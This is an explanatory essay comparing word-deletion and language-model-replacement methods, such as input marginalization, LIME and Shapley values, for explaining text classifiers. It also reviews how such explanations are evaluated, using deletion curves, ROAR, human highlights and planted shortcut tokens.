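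Excluding the original word also makes the average depend on that word, so it no longer describes the text with the gap. The consistency proof by Covert and colleagues covers only the average over all candidates, including the original.

Drawing replacements without regard to the context also avoids the limit. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes a causal argument for doing so, based on the idea that removing a feature should break its connection with the remaining features. The probability of restoring "hot" would then be its overall frequency in the language, so 1 − q would be close to 1. But most of the resulting sentences would be nonsense, and Kim and colleagues got misleading explanations from word frequencies.

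Reporting q and f(x) − m separately would be more informative than choosing between the two scores, and input marginalization already computes everything needed for both. For "hot", a reader would see that BERT could guess the word and how the classifier responded to the few alternatives. With q as high as 0.9997, the reader would know not to put much trust in that response.

### Redundant words under deletion

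Plain deletion does not scale relevance by 1 − q. It would give "hot" a relevance of 0.89 for the invented classifier that checks for the word, which correctly reflects the classifier's reliance on it. However, deletion misses reliance on redundant words.

*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs two features for a network so that either one is enough to produce the full output. Deletion gives both a score of zero, although they deserve equal credit. Outside text classification, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in teams of language-model agents where every agent has an identical clone. When any one agent is removed, its clone still does the work, so leave-one-out scores fall sharply.

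Deletion and replacement therefore tend to miss different words. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", deletion missed "forced", which BERT could not easily guess. In the example with the invented classifier, replacement misses "hot".

Some words are both predictable and redundant. If a review praised "superb acting, superb music and a superb script", BERT would probably restore any one missing "superb" from the pattern of the other two. If we deleted one without replacing it, the other two would probably be enough to keep the prediction positive. Both methods would then give each "superb" a low relevance, although the word is the main reason for the prediction.

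## How can these explanations be judged, and does replacement beat deletion?

Explanation methods can contradict each other about the same word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four common methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one film review. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with certain predictions could not tell from these rankings whether it does.

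There is no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers rely on indirect tests. But Harbecke argues that most objective tests can be turned into an explanation method that passes them perfectly. For example, a test might check whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the prediction more than deleting any other word. A method can pass by deleting each word separately and ranking the words by how much the prediction changes, which is how plain deletion works. OLM, too, grew out of a test, since Harbecke first intended the theory behind it as a way to test other methods.

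Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove this for two measures. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The other is the rank correlation between the words' relevances and the falls in probability when each word is removed alone. Plain deletion gets the best possible value on both. (For the first measure, the proof needs two classes. With three, the word whose removal hurts the predicted class most may not be the one that lets another class overtake it.)

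Zhou and Shah then ask why anyone uses a method that wasn't designed to optimise the measure. They searched directly for the word rankings that score best on two popular measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and these rankings easily beat those from five established methods. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being informative once people optimise it, but Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. The rankings also did well on average on other measures and performed comparably well in tests with known answers. They still recommend judging explanations by how much they help people with a practical task.

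Harbecke doubts that a general test exists and prefers to judge a method by its axioms. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* goes further and treats its score's derivation from statistical first principles as a built-in check of correctness. But a derivation only guarantees that the score equals the quantity it was derived from. OLM also has a sound derivation, yet it gives "hot" in "hot air balloons" almost no relevance even if the classifier depends on the word.

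### Measures that remove the top-ranked words

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, measured after each word is removed, from most to least relevant. A lower score is better, because removing the words that matter most should make the probability fall quickly. Pham and colleagues stop after removing 20% of the tokens, about four in a typical SST sentence.

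Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. For a text of L words, Zhou and Shah define them as

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the l top-ranked words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(the l top-ranked words alone)]

where both sums run from l = 0 to l = L. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction collapses without the top-ranked words. Low sufficiency means that those words are enough to restore it. Hase and colleagues average over a few chosen fractions of the text instead of every possible number of words.

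Take an invented review, "truly superb acting", and an explanation that ranks "superb" first, "truly" second and "acting" third:

| Number of top-ranked words (l) | Text without them | Probability of "positive" | Those words alone | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | truly superb acting | 0.90 | (empty) | 0.50 |
| 1 | truly acting | 0.40 | superb | 0.85 |
| 2 | acting | 0.45 | truly superb | 0.88 |
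| 3 | (empty) | 0.50 | truly superb acting | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.40)/4 = 0.34, and sufficiency is (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0)/4 = 0.12. Comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the average height of the deletion curve, so it gives the same information as a deletion score computed by removing words until the text is empty.

All these measures assume that the probability falls because the text has lost evidence, but the classifier may be reacting to the oddness of a text like "truly acting". The objections to deleting one word apply even more strongly to these measures, because they delete several. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, even a random ranking of the words got a comprehensiveness of 0.218, against 0.509 for the ranking from plain deletion.

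The scores can also improve without any change in the explanations, because they depend on how confident the model is. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) inflates both measures by manipulating the model's confidence while keeping the original predictions and explanations.

To avoid odd texts, Kim and colleagues proposed a version of the deletion score that replaces each top-ranked token with one predicted by BERT instead of removing it. They stop after replacing 20% of the tokens, because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly intact texts and might do badly with more gaps.

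### The original case for replacement

Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization with replacing words by either the unknown-word token or the padding token. On 700 sentences from SST-2, input marginalization had the best average replacement-based deletion score, at 0.4972, compared with 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for the padding token (lower is better).

Their other two tests used the sentiment labels that SST-2 provides for single words. The first was the comparison of neutral words. Input marginalization did better on it, but so would any method that shrank every score. The second measured what share of the words labelled positive were among the ten highest-scoring tokens in each of 100 sentences. The share averaged 0.72 for input marginalization and 0.64 for the padding token.

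Those shares are less impressive than they look, because if a sentence has 20 tokens, ten chosen at random will include half of the positive words on average. Replacing words with the padding token was therefore not far above chance, and input marginalization was only moderately better.

A bigger gap in the case for replacement is that Kim and colleagues never tested plain deletion. Their results could show that replacement beats a padding token in the middle of a sentence, but not that it beats leaving the word out.

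### Each method wins on its own measure

Pham and colleagues reproduced the result and added plain deletion. They also scored every method twice, once with a measure that deletes the top-ranked tokens and once with a measure that replaces them with BERT's first choice. Lower is better throughout:

| Dataset and measure | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Plain deletion |
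| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, measure replaces tokens | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, measure deletes tokens | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, measure replaces tokens | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, measure deletes tokens | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

Input marginalization is the best method whenever the measure replaces tokens and the worst whenever it deletes them. Plain deletion is the best whenever the measure deletes tokens. The same reversal between the two appeared on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the replacements instead of BERT. (To save computation, Pham and colleagues averaged over BERT's ten likeliest tokens only. On SST-2, this moved input marginalization's scores by no more than 0.01.)

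The reason is that the measure repeats the calculation that produced the explanation. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95, and two of its words behave like this:

| Word | Probability after deleting it | Probability after replacing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Plain deletion ranks word A first, and replacement ranks word B first. If we measure the effect of deleting the top-ranked word, plain deletion scores 0.40 and replacement scores 0.85, so plain deletion wins because lower is better. If we measure the effect of replacing that word instead, plain deletion scores 0.80 and replacement scores 0.30, so replacement wins. We could have predicted both results from the definitions, so they don't show which word the classifier relies on.

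The replacement-based measure also works poorly for predictable words, as replacement itself does. If an explanation ranks "hot" first and BERT's first choice is "hot", the measure puts the same word back and the classifier's probability doesn't change. The explanation then gets a poor score for that step, even if the classifier depends entirely on "hot".

The advantage is certain only for the first word, and only if the measure and the explanation replace words in exactly the same way. Input marginalization doesn't match the measure exactly, because it averages over many candidates while the measure uses one. After the first word, the advantage is no longer certain because the words interact. Comprehensiveness deletes words until none are left, and in Zhou and Shah's experiments plain deletion ranked behind LIME (0.682) and slightly behind Integrated Gradients. The first few words matter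 more when the measure stops at 20%.

One proposed remedy is to count how often the predicted class changes, instead of measuring how far the probability falls. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* does this in its deletion test. It notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a feature, should in theory be unbeatable at predicting changes in probability, and suggests that counting class changes may weaken this advantage. But counting class changes can't remove the advantage entirely, because Zhou and Shah's proof covers them too, and with two classes plain deletion is still unbeatable for the first word.

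A recent comparison on models that process both images and text has the same problem. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ReAGent, a 2024 method that replaces tokens with a language model's predictions. When they ranked image and text tokens together on the MMStar benchmark, ReAGent had the worst deletion score of eight methods, 0.325, against 0.180 for their own method. This is weak evidence against replacement because their test removes tokens, their method uses the effect of padding out the image or the text to balance the scores of the two, and ReAGent was designed for text.

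### Retraining the classifier

ROAR removes the top-ranked words from every text in the dataset, trains a new classifier on the remaining text, and measures its accuracy. If the top-ranked words were the informative ones, the new classifier should do badly. Because it was trained on texts with missing words, such texts are familiar to it.

Pham and colleagues ran ROAR on SST-2, training five classifiers for each setting. They also ran a version that replaces the top-ranked words with BERT's predictions. Without any removal, the average accuracy was 92.62%. Lower accuracy is better:

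| Share of words | Plain deletion | Input marginalization | Random words | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% removed | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% | 0.037 |
| 20% removed | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% | 0.174 |
| 30% removed | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% | 0.197 |
| 10% replaced | 76.79% | 77.36% | 89.38% | 0.267 |
| 20% replaced | 71.95% | 71.56% | 88.23% | 0.631 |
| 30% replaced | 67.62% | 67.68% | 85.21% | 0.925 |

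The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between plain deletion and input marginalization if the two were equally good. Only the first row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it favours plain deletion. However, if the six comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one p-value as low as 0.037 would be about 20% even with no real difference.

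Both methods are far better than random at finding words that carry sentiment. Removing a random tenth of the words lowers accuracy by about 3 points, while removing the tenth chosen by either method lowers it by 16 to 18. Their ROAR results are nearly the same. Pham and colleagues fairly conclude that they found no evidence that input marginalization is better than plain deletion, but this isn't evidence that replacement is worse.

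Another problem with ROAR is that it measures how much information about the label remains in the text, while an explanation should identify what the original classifier used. For example, if every positive review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original classifier relies only on "superb", a correct explanation ranks "superb" first. But after ROAR removes it, the new classifier can learn from "brilliant" and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

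The removal itself can also reveal the label. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe this leak in *F-Fidelity*, and earlier work had found it in images. In text, an explanation that always picked a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones would let the new classifier predict the label from the missing punctuation. Pham and colleagues' results for LIME may show such a leak, since accuracy rose from 75.30% to 77.45% when they removed 30% of the words instead of 20%. Removing more words can't add evidence to a text unless the choice of words reveals something about the label.

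Zheng and colleagues try to prevent the leak by training the classifier further on texts with randomly chosen words masked, then using that single model to test every explanation. They remove only a random part of the top-ranked words, so the test texts resemble those the model was trained on. To check the measure, they take a reasonable explanation and add more and more noise to it. A good measure should give better scores to the versions with less noise.

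On one set of photographs, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the wrong order, and F-Fidelity did much better. On SST-2, ordinary removal already ranked them correctly, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. Detecting added noise is easier than choosing between two serious methods. The text experiments started only from Integrated Gradients, so they did not test language-model replacement.

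Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that F-Fidelity tests a modified model rather than the one people are using. Hase and colleagues give the same reply to the argument for retraining.

### Agreement with people

Pham and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked as important. They turned each explanation into a set of highlighted words by keeping those with a relevance above a threshold, then calculated three numbers. Precision is the share of the method's highlighted words that people had also marked. Recall is the share of the people's words that the method highlighted. Overlap is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. In each cell, the first figure is for input marginalization and the second for plain deletion:

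| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.513, 0.476 | 0.525, 0.608 | 0.238, 0.276 |
| e-SNLI, marked by at least two people | 0.460, 0.487 | 0.609, 0.616 | 0.332, 0.342 |
| e-SNLI, marked by three people | 0.381, 0.469 | 0.570, 0.588 | 0.281, 0.341 |
| MultiRC | 0.178, 0.194 | 0.063, 0.288 | 0.044, 0.089 |

Plain deletion agrees with people better than input marginalization does on every measure except precision on SST. Input marginalization probably has higher precision there because it highlighted 30% of the tokens, compared with 40% for plain deletion, and highlighting fewer words usually raises precision and lowers recall.

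The large gap on MultiRC may partly come from the thresholds. Pham and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method from a list that started at 0.05. On SST and MultiRC, that lowest value was best for both methods, so an even lower one might have been better. This matters most for input marginalization on MultiRC, where the average magnitude of its relevance scores was only 0.02. It highlighted 6% of the tokens, while people had marked 16%. Comparing how the methods ranked the words, without any threshold, would have been fairer to a method that gives small scores.

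Kim and colleagues also used human labels, but they compared replacement with the padding token (0.72 against 0.64) rather than with plain deletion. Their result seems to conflict with these results, but they can both be right if padding is a poor way to remove a word.

An explanation's agreement with people measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Harbecke gives several reasons why the two can differ. The model may be wrong, in which case a correct explanation should point to whatever caused the error. It may also use patterns that experts overlook, or accidental features of the data that no expert would choose.

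Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers trained on long film reviews, which learned to largely ignore the rest of the text if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person asked to mark the evidence might well choose the reviewer's complaints instead. If explanations were scored against that person's marks, one that correctly highlighted the rating would score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the complaints.

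Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that match human highlights are also more faithful, using three language models on e-SNLI. For each explanation, they measured its overlap with human highlights and how well its top-ranked words preserved the prediction compared with random words. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. The second measure is only a proxy for faithfulness, so the result shows that the two kinds of test disagree but doesn't show which is right.

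### Testing with more than one kind of removal

If every measure favours some way of removing words, one response is to use several and see whether they agree. Basu and Chakraborty do this with seven language models that have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They keep the top-ranked 20% of the tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

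Their example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with an explanation that selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the full review a probability of 0.78 and an empty one 0.50:

| Treatment of the other words | Resulting text | Probability | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deleted | gorgeous seductive | 0.72 | 92% |
| filled from other texts | gorgeous a seductive an | 0.61 | 68% |

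The explanation is the same in both rows, but it looks much better when the test deletes words. The choice between deletion and filling can therefore change the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, explanations taken from the model's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with filling, which is worse than random. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two rates were nearly the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching between deletion and filling moved 5 of the 28 model-dataset combinations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence.

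They recommend trusting a result when the treatments agree, and regarding the gap as uncertainty when they don't. By that rule, Pham and colleagues' deletion scores don't show whether input marginalization is better than plain deletion, because which method scores better depends on the treatment.

Comparing explanations with random words is also useful, because removing almost any words damages the prediction, so a poor explanation could easily get a good raw score. In 18 of 56 tests with deletion, the explanation did worse than random words. In a related test on the reasoning steps of larger models, one explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat random steps only 19% of the time.

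Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations from attention weights and gradients, not from language-model replacement. Their filled-in texts also don't show whether filling in words produces more natural text than deleting them. For example, "gorgeous a seductive an" has the right length, but it is no more like a review than "gorgeous seductive".

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses generated text instead. In its tests, a model called a counterfactual generator rewrites a text so that it still resembles text the model being tested was trained on. Different generators gave consistent results, while other ways of replacing tokens did not. According to the paper, this is especially important for general-purpose models that have had no further training on the task. Natural test texts remove one source of error, but they would not make a comparison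 of replacement and deletion neutral, because an explanation that also uses generated words could have the same kind of advantage that input marginalization had on Kim and colleagues' measure.

### Planting the right answer

The most direct way around the lack of a correct explanation is to train a classifier whose correct explanation is known. Bastings and colleagues do this by planting a shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label. Their procedure has four main steps:

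1. Choose a rule that uses tokens absent from the dataset, such as "a text containing #0 is negative and a text containing #1 is positive".
2. Insert the tokens into copies of some texts, label those copies according to the rule, and add them to the original training data.
3. Train a classifier on the mixture, and check that it follows the rule on new texts.
4. Explain its predictions, and count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

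They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, so #0 before #1 means one class and the reverse means the other. The second and third kinds resemble real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough to determine the label.

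In the third step's check, classifiers trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly, while those trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The classifiers trained on the mixture must therefore have used the planted tokens. Unlike ROAR, this test concerns the same classifier that the explanation describes. It also doesn't depend on what people find convincing, whereas human highlights do.

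Harbecke and Alt rejected gradients for text on theoretical grounds, but in these results the overall size of the gradient was the best guide to BERT's planted tokens. It put at least 99% of them at the top in seven of nine combinations of dataset and rule, and 87% in the worst. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding found only 29% to 59%. The size of the gradient was much less reliable for an LSTM, an older recurrent network. A theoretical objection to a group of methods evidently doesn't predict how well each method will work on a particular classifier.

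Bastings and colleagues did not test single-word occlusion or language-model replacement. The closest method they tested was LIME, which removes many words at once. Placeholders worked better than deletion on average, and the unknown-word token usually worked better than the mask token. They suggest the unknown-word token did better because the classifier had encountered it during training on its task. This fits the view that unfamiliar inputs distort explanations, but it doesn't show whether natural replacements would help when only one word is missing.

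Input marginalization's main weakness is that it can give little relevance to a word the classifier depends on if the language model can easily guess that word. Testing the method with a planted token such as #0 would be easy but would miss this weakness. Such a token never occurs in ordinary text, so BERT would almost never restore it, and the factor 1 − q would be close to 1. The test needs a shortcut that BERT can guess. For example, researchers could insert "hot air balloon" into some reviews and "air balloon" into others, and let the word "hot" determine the label. BERT would probably restore "hot" nearly every time, so replacement would give it almost no relevance. Deleting "hot" would turn the first phrase into the second and reveal the rule.

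A second test could target deletion by training the classifier that Harbecke and Alt imagined, which rates all ungrammatical text as negative. Researchers would add damaged reviews labeled "negative" to the training data and plant a token that makes intact reviews positive. Deletion would then give high relevance to almost every word in an intact review containing the token, and might fail to single out the token. Replacement would be more likely to find it, because its comparison sentences would mostly be intact.

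## What happens when many words are removed at once?

OLM replaces one word at a time and keeps the rest of the review fixed. In "good film , but very glum .", it can replace "good" or "glum" but not both, so it never produces a sentence such as "dull film , but very funny .", where the criticism comes first and the praise second. It therefore can't measure the two words' combined effect on the classifier's prediction.

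To measure two words jointly, we can remove both:

r(i, j) = f(x) − f(x without words i and j)

If the words acted separately, this joint relevance would equal r(i) + r(j). In these invented cases it doesn't:

| Text and class | Full text | Without one word | Without the other word | Without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "superb acting, superb script", positive | 0.95 | 0.93 (one "superb") | 0.93 (other "superb") | 0.50 |
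| "the film is not interesting", negative | 0.95 | 0.05 ("not") | 0.60 ("interesting") | 0.50 |

Each "superb" has a relevance of 0.02, but the pair has 0.45. In the other text, "not" has 0.90 and "interesting" has 0.35, which add up to 1.25, but removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.45. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) use "not interesting" to show how misleading single-word occlusion can be. The method marks "interesting" as a sign of a negative review because the text becomes less negative without it.

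A 20-word text has 190 pairs of words and more than a million subsets, far too many to show a reader. LIME and Shapley-value methods both remove many sets of words and condense the results into one number per word.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one input. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) sets out the steps for text:

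1. Choose a random number s between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, then choose s of those words at random.
2. Delete every occurrence of the chosen words and run the classifier on what is left.
3. Repeat this many times. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 samples per text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present.

The fit in the last step minimises

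Σ π(k) · (f(sample k) − b − Σ w(j) · z(k, j))² + a penalty on large coefficients

Here z(k, j) is 1 if sample k contains word j and 0 if it doesn't, b is a constant, and π(k) gives more weight to samples that resemble the original text. The coefficient w(j) is the relevance of word j.

LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so it would remove both copies of "superb" together and measure the drop to 0.50. This doesn't help with "not interesting", because a linear model gives each word the same effect whichever other words are present.

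### Shapley values

Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time in random order, and recording how much the prediction changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of word i is the average change over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, n is the number of words, and v(S) is the prediction when only the words in S are present. For two words, the formula averages the effects of adding the word first and adding it last. Each "superb" gets ½ × (0.93 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.93) = 0.225, so the two share the joint relevance of 0.45 equally.

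For "not interesting", with the other words held fixed, "not" gets 0.50 and "interesting" gets −0.05. These also add up to 0.45. The value for "interesting" is small because two large effects largely cancel. The word lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.45 without "not" and raises it by 0.35 with "not".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that Shapley values solve a weighted regression like LIME's, with weights that depend only on how many words are present. Like occlusion, both LIME and Shapley values need a stand-in for the missing words.

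### How badly do these samples disturb the classifier?

LIME deletes about half of a text on average, so its samples are much stranger than a sentence with one missing word. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on their three datasets. LIME's samples did far more damage:

| Dataset | Accuracy on intact texts | Fall on LIME's samples | Accuracy on LIME's samples |
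| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 87.83% | 16.38 points | 71.45% |
| e-SNLI | 90.92% | 25.74 points | 65.18% |
| MultiRC | 69.10% | 17.85 points | 51.25% |

On MultiRC, where the classifier chooses between "true" and "false", this is hardly better than chance. LIME fits its linear model to these predictions, so anything that distorts them can affect the relevances.

Lost information, rather than distortion, probably explains some of the 16-point fall on SST and could explain much of it. In the ROAR test on SST-2, removing a random 30% of the words lowered accuracy by 7 points even after retraining, and removing half would presumably lower it further. Still, distortion could have a larger effect here than when only one word is missing, so there is a better reason to try natural replacements.

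### Filling LIME's gaps

Pham and colleagues tested this by letting BERT fill the gaps in LIME's samples. The table shows the accuracy of retrained SST-2 classifiers after removing or replacing the top-ranked words, where lower is better. The last column repeats their results for plain deletion:

| Share of words | LIME | LIME with BERT | Plain deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% removed | 75.51% | 73.99% | 74.59% |
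| 20% removed | 75.30% | 72.22% | 68.94% |
| 30% removed | 77.45% | 70.82% | 67.89% |
| 10% replaced | 78.14% | 74.13% | 76.79% |
| 20% replaced | 73.44% | 70.44% | 71.95% |
| 30% replaced | 70.57% | 70.48% | 67.62% |

LIME does better with BERT in every row, and in three further comparisons where the measure used a BERT model trained on SST-2 text. This is the best evidence in the study that natural replacements help. The largest difference, 77.45% against 70.82%, probably exaggerates the benefit, because the words that ordinary LIME removed at 30% may have given away the label. Most of the other differences are between 1.5 and 4 points. Even with BERT, LIME isn't clearly better than plain deletion, which has the lower accuracy in three of the six rows.

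Using BERT to replace the removed words did not make LIME's explanations match human highlights more closely. On SST, the overlap was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with BERT. Training BERT further on SST-2 made it better at predicting missing words in film reviews, but the overlap was still only 0.313.

Pham and colleagues used only BERT's top candidate for each gap, because averaging over many candidates would have been too slow. They also argue that the top candidate has most of the probability, at least 0.81. But that figure comes from texts with one gap, and only from cases where the top candidate was the original word. With half the text missing, the top candidate's probability should be much lower. Drawing one random candidate per gap would represent the alternatives better over 1,000 samples, without any extra runs of the classifier.

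Mihaila and colleagues have a large language model fill all the gaps in a sample while keeping the other words unchanged. They chose this over free paraphrasing because a paraphrase can change vocabulary, tone and sentence structure together, making it impossible to tell which change affected the prediction. In their tests on SST-2, agreement with human highlights was 0.681 for gap-filling and 0.439 for an earlier method based on paraphrases; chance level is 0.5.

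They also report improvements over ordinary LIME of 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA, which imply LIME scores of about 0.51, 0.33 and 0.25. The CoLA score is so far below chance that reversing LIME's ranking would give about 0.75, well above the 0.598 of their own method. Broken sentences could make LIME's ranking random, but they don't obviously explain why it would be backwards. A mismatch in the signs of the scores, for example, could reverse it, so the comparison is weak evidence that natural text helps.

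When the generator has to push a text towards another label, the procedure deliberately masks words that seem important beforehand, such as strong sentiment words. Large language models have learned which words people associate with a sentiment, and this could bring the explanation closer to human highlights without making it more faithful to the classifier.

### Filling several gaps together

Replacements for different gaps have to fit each other as well as the surrounding text. Kim and colleagues extend input marginalization to two words by using the chain rule of probability:

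f(x without i and j) = Σ Σ p(u | context) · p(w | context, u) · f(x with u in place i and w in place j)

The sums run over all candidates u and w, and the context is the text without either word. BERT first predicts u with both positions masked. We then insert u, and BERT predicts w at the position still masked. The same steps extend to three or more words.

Filling the gaps independently would use p(w | context) instead of p(w | context, u), so the second word would ignore the first. Suppose that "___ film , but very ___" has only two sensible completions, "good … slow" and "dull … funny", each with a probability of one half. Independent filling also produces the two mixed pairs:

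| Completion | Probability with the chain rule | Probability with independent filling | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good … slow | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| dull … funny | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| good … funny | 0 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| dull … slow | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The average prediction is 0.75 with the chain rule and 0.625 with independent filling. If the original review was "good film , but very slow", its two adjectives have a joint relevance of −0.05 with the chain rule and +0.075 with independent filling. Half of the independent completions also misuse "but", an oddity that replacement should prevent.

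The chain rule takes a lot of computation because two gaps have about 930 million possible completions in BERT's vocabulary. Roughly 626,000 would remain even with the threshold that Kim and colleagues chose for single words. Sampling avoids going through them all by drawing one word, inserting it, and then drawing the next.

Filling the gaps one at a time doesn't guarantee good text, however. Harbecke expects the language model's errors to accumulate when several words are missing. If each new word suits the text with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, ten new words all suit it with a probability of only 0.35. In practice, one poor choice can also lead to another, because it becomes part of the context for the next gap. LIME's texts, with half their words missing, are also unlike those BERT was trained on, where only 15% of the words were hidden.

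In Lu's example, a BERT model trained further on the dataset was given only the first four words of the review "most new movies have a bright sheen" and produced "most new movies have gone the back". However, Pham and colleagues got similar results for LIME whether BERT filled all the gaps at once or one at a time. Incoherent combinations may therefore matter less than the example with "but" suggests, at least when BERT always inserts its top candidate.

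### Replacing the surrounding words instead

Jin and colleagues use a language model the other way round. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, keeps the phrase that it is explaining and replaces the words around it. For each new context, it records the classifier's score with the phrase and again with padding tokens in the phrase's place. The importance of the phrase is the average difference:

φ(phrase) = average over sampled contexts of [s(context with phrase) − s(context with padding)]

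Here s is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues replaced up to ten neighbouring words and drew 20 contexts for each phrase.

The method aims to measure what a phrase contributes regardless of the particular words around it. Scoring "not", "interesting" and "not interesting" separately can show how much of the phrase's effect comes from combining the words. The comparison shows that "not" reverses the effect of "interesting", which can't be seen from a single score for "interesting".

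For BERT classifiers, the scores agreed much better with two yardsticks than ordinary padding did:

| Dataset and yardstick | Correlation with padding alone | Correlation with Sampling and Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, words in a linear model | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| SST-2, human scores for phrases | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Yelp reviews, words in a linear model | 0.38 | 0.70 |

The linear model gives each word the same coefficient in every context. A method that averages over contexts should match those coefficients more closely by design, so the gains for single words don't show that it is more faithful to BERT. Nor do the human scores, which measure plausibility. Kim and colleagues also object that the method still replaces the phrase with padding, so it doesn't solve the problem of off-distribution inputs.

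Pham and colleagues suggest that replacing whole phrases with BERT's predictions might work better than replacing single words, because losing several adjacent words affects the classifier more. They did not test this. Replacing all of "hot air balloons" would at least prevent BERT from using two of the words to guess the third.

### Should the replacements fit the words that remain?

A language model replaces removed words with ones that suit the rest of the text, so the replacements depend on the words that remain. Researchers disagree about whether missing features should depend on the remaining ones when computing Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to argue that they should not.

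Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is simply f = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal chance. We want to explain the output for the input (1, 1). Conditional sampling draws a missing input to match the known one, while independent sampling ignores the known one:

| Known inputs | Average output, conditional sampling | Average output, independent sampling |
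| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The sampling methods differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is missing. Conditional sampling infers that x₁ must also be 1. The Shapley values are then:

- Conditional: x₁ gets ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25, and x₂ gets the same.
- Independent: x₁ gets ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and x₂ gets 0.

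Conditional sampling gives x₂ half of the credit although the model ignores it. Replacing x₁ alone, conditional on x₂, is an extreme case of the problem with "hot". The replacement is always 1, so x₁ gets a relevance of 0 although it is the only input that the model uses.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent sampling is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They argue that an explanation should show how the output changes when we set some of the program's inputs ourselves. Setting x₂ to 1 has no effect on x₁ inside the program, even if the two always agree in the outside world. When several features are missing, the method draws them together from their usual distribution, so they should still fit each other, but they don't have to fit the features that remain.

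Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional sampling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. In the small example, a model with f = x₂ would give the same output as f = x₁ on every input that occurs. Independent sampling explains the two models in opposite ways, while conditional sampling gives both the same explanation. Frye and colleagues argue that this matters when someone wants to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

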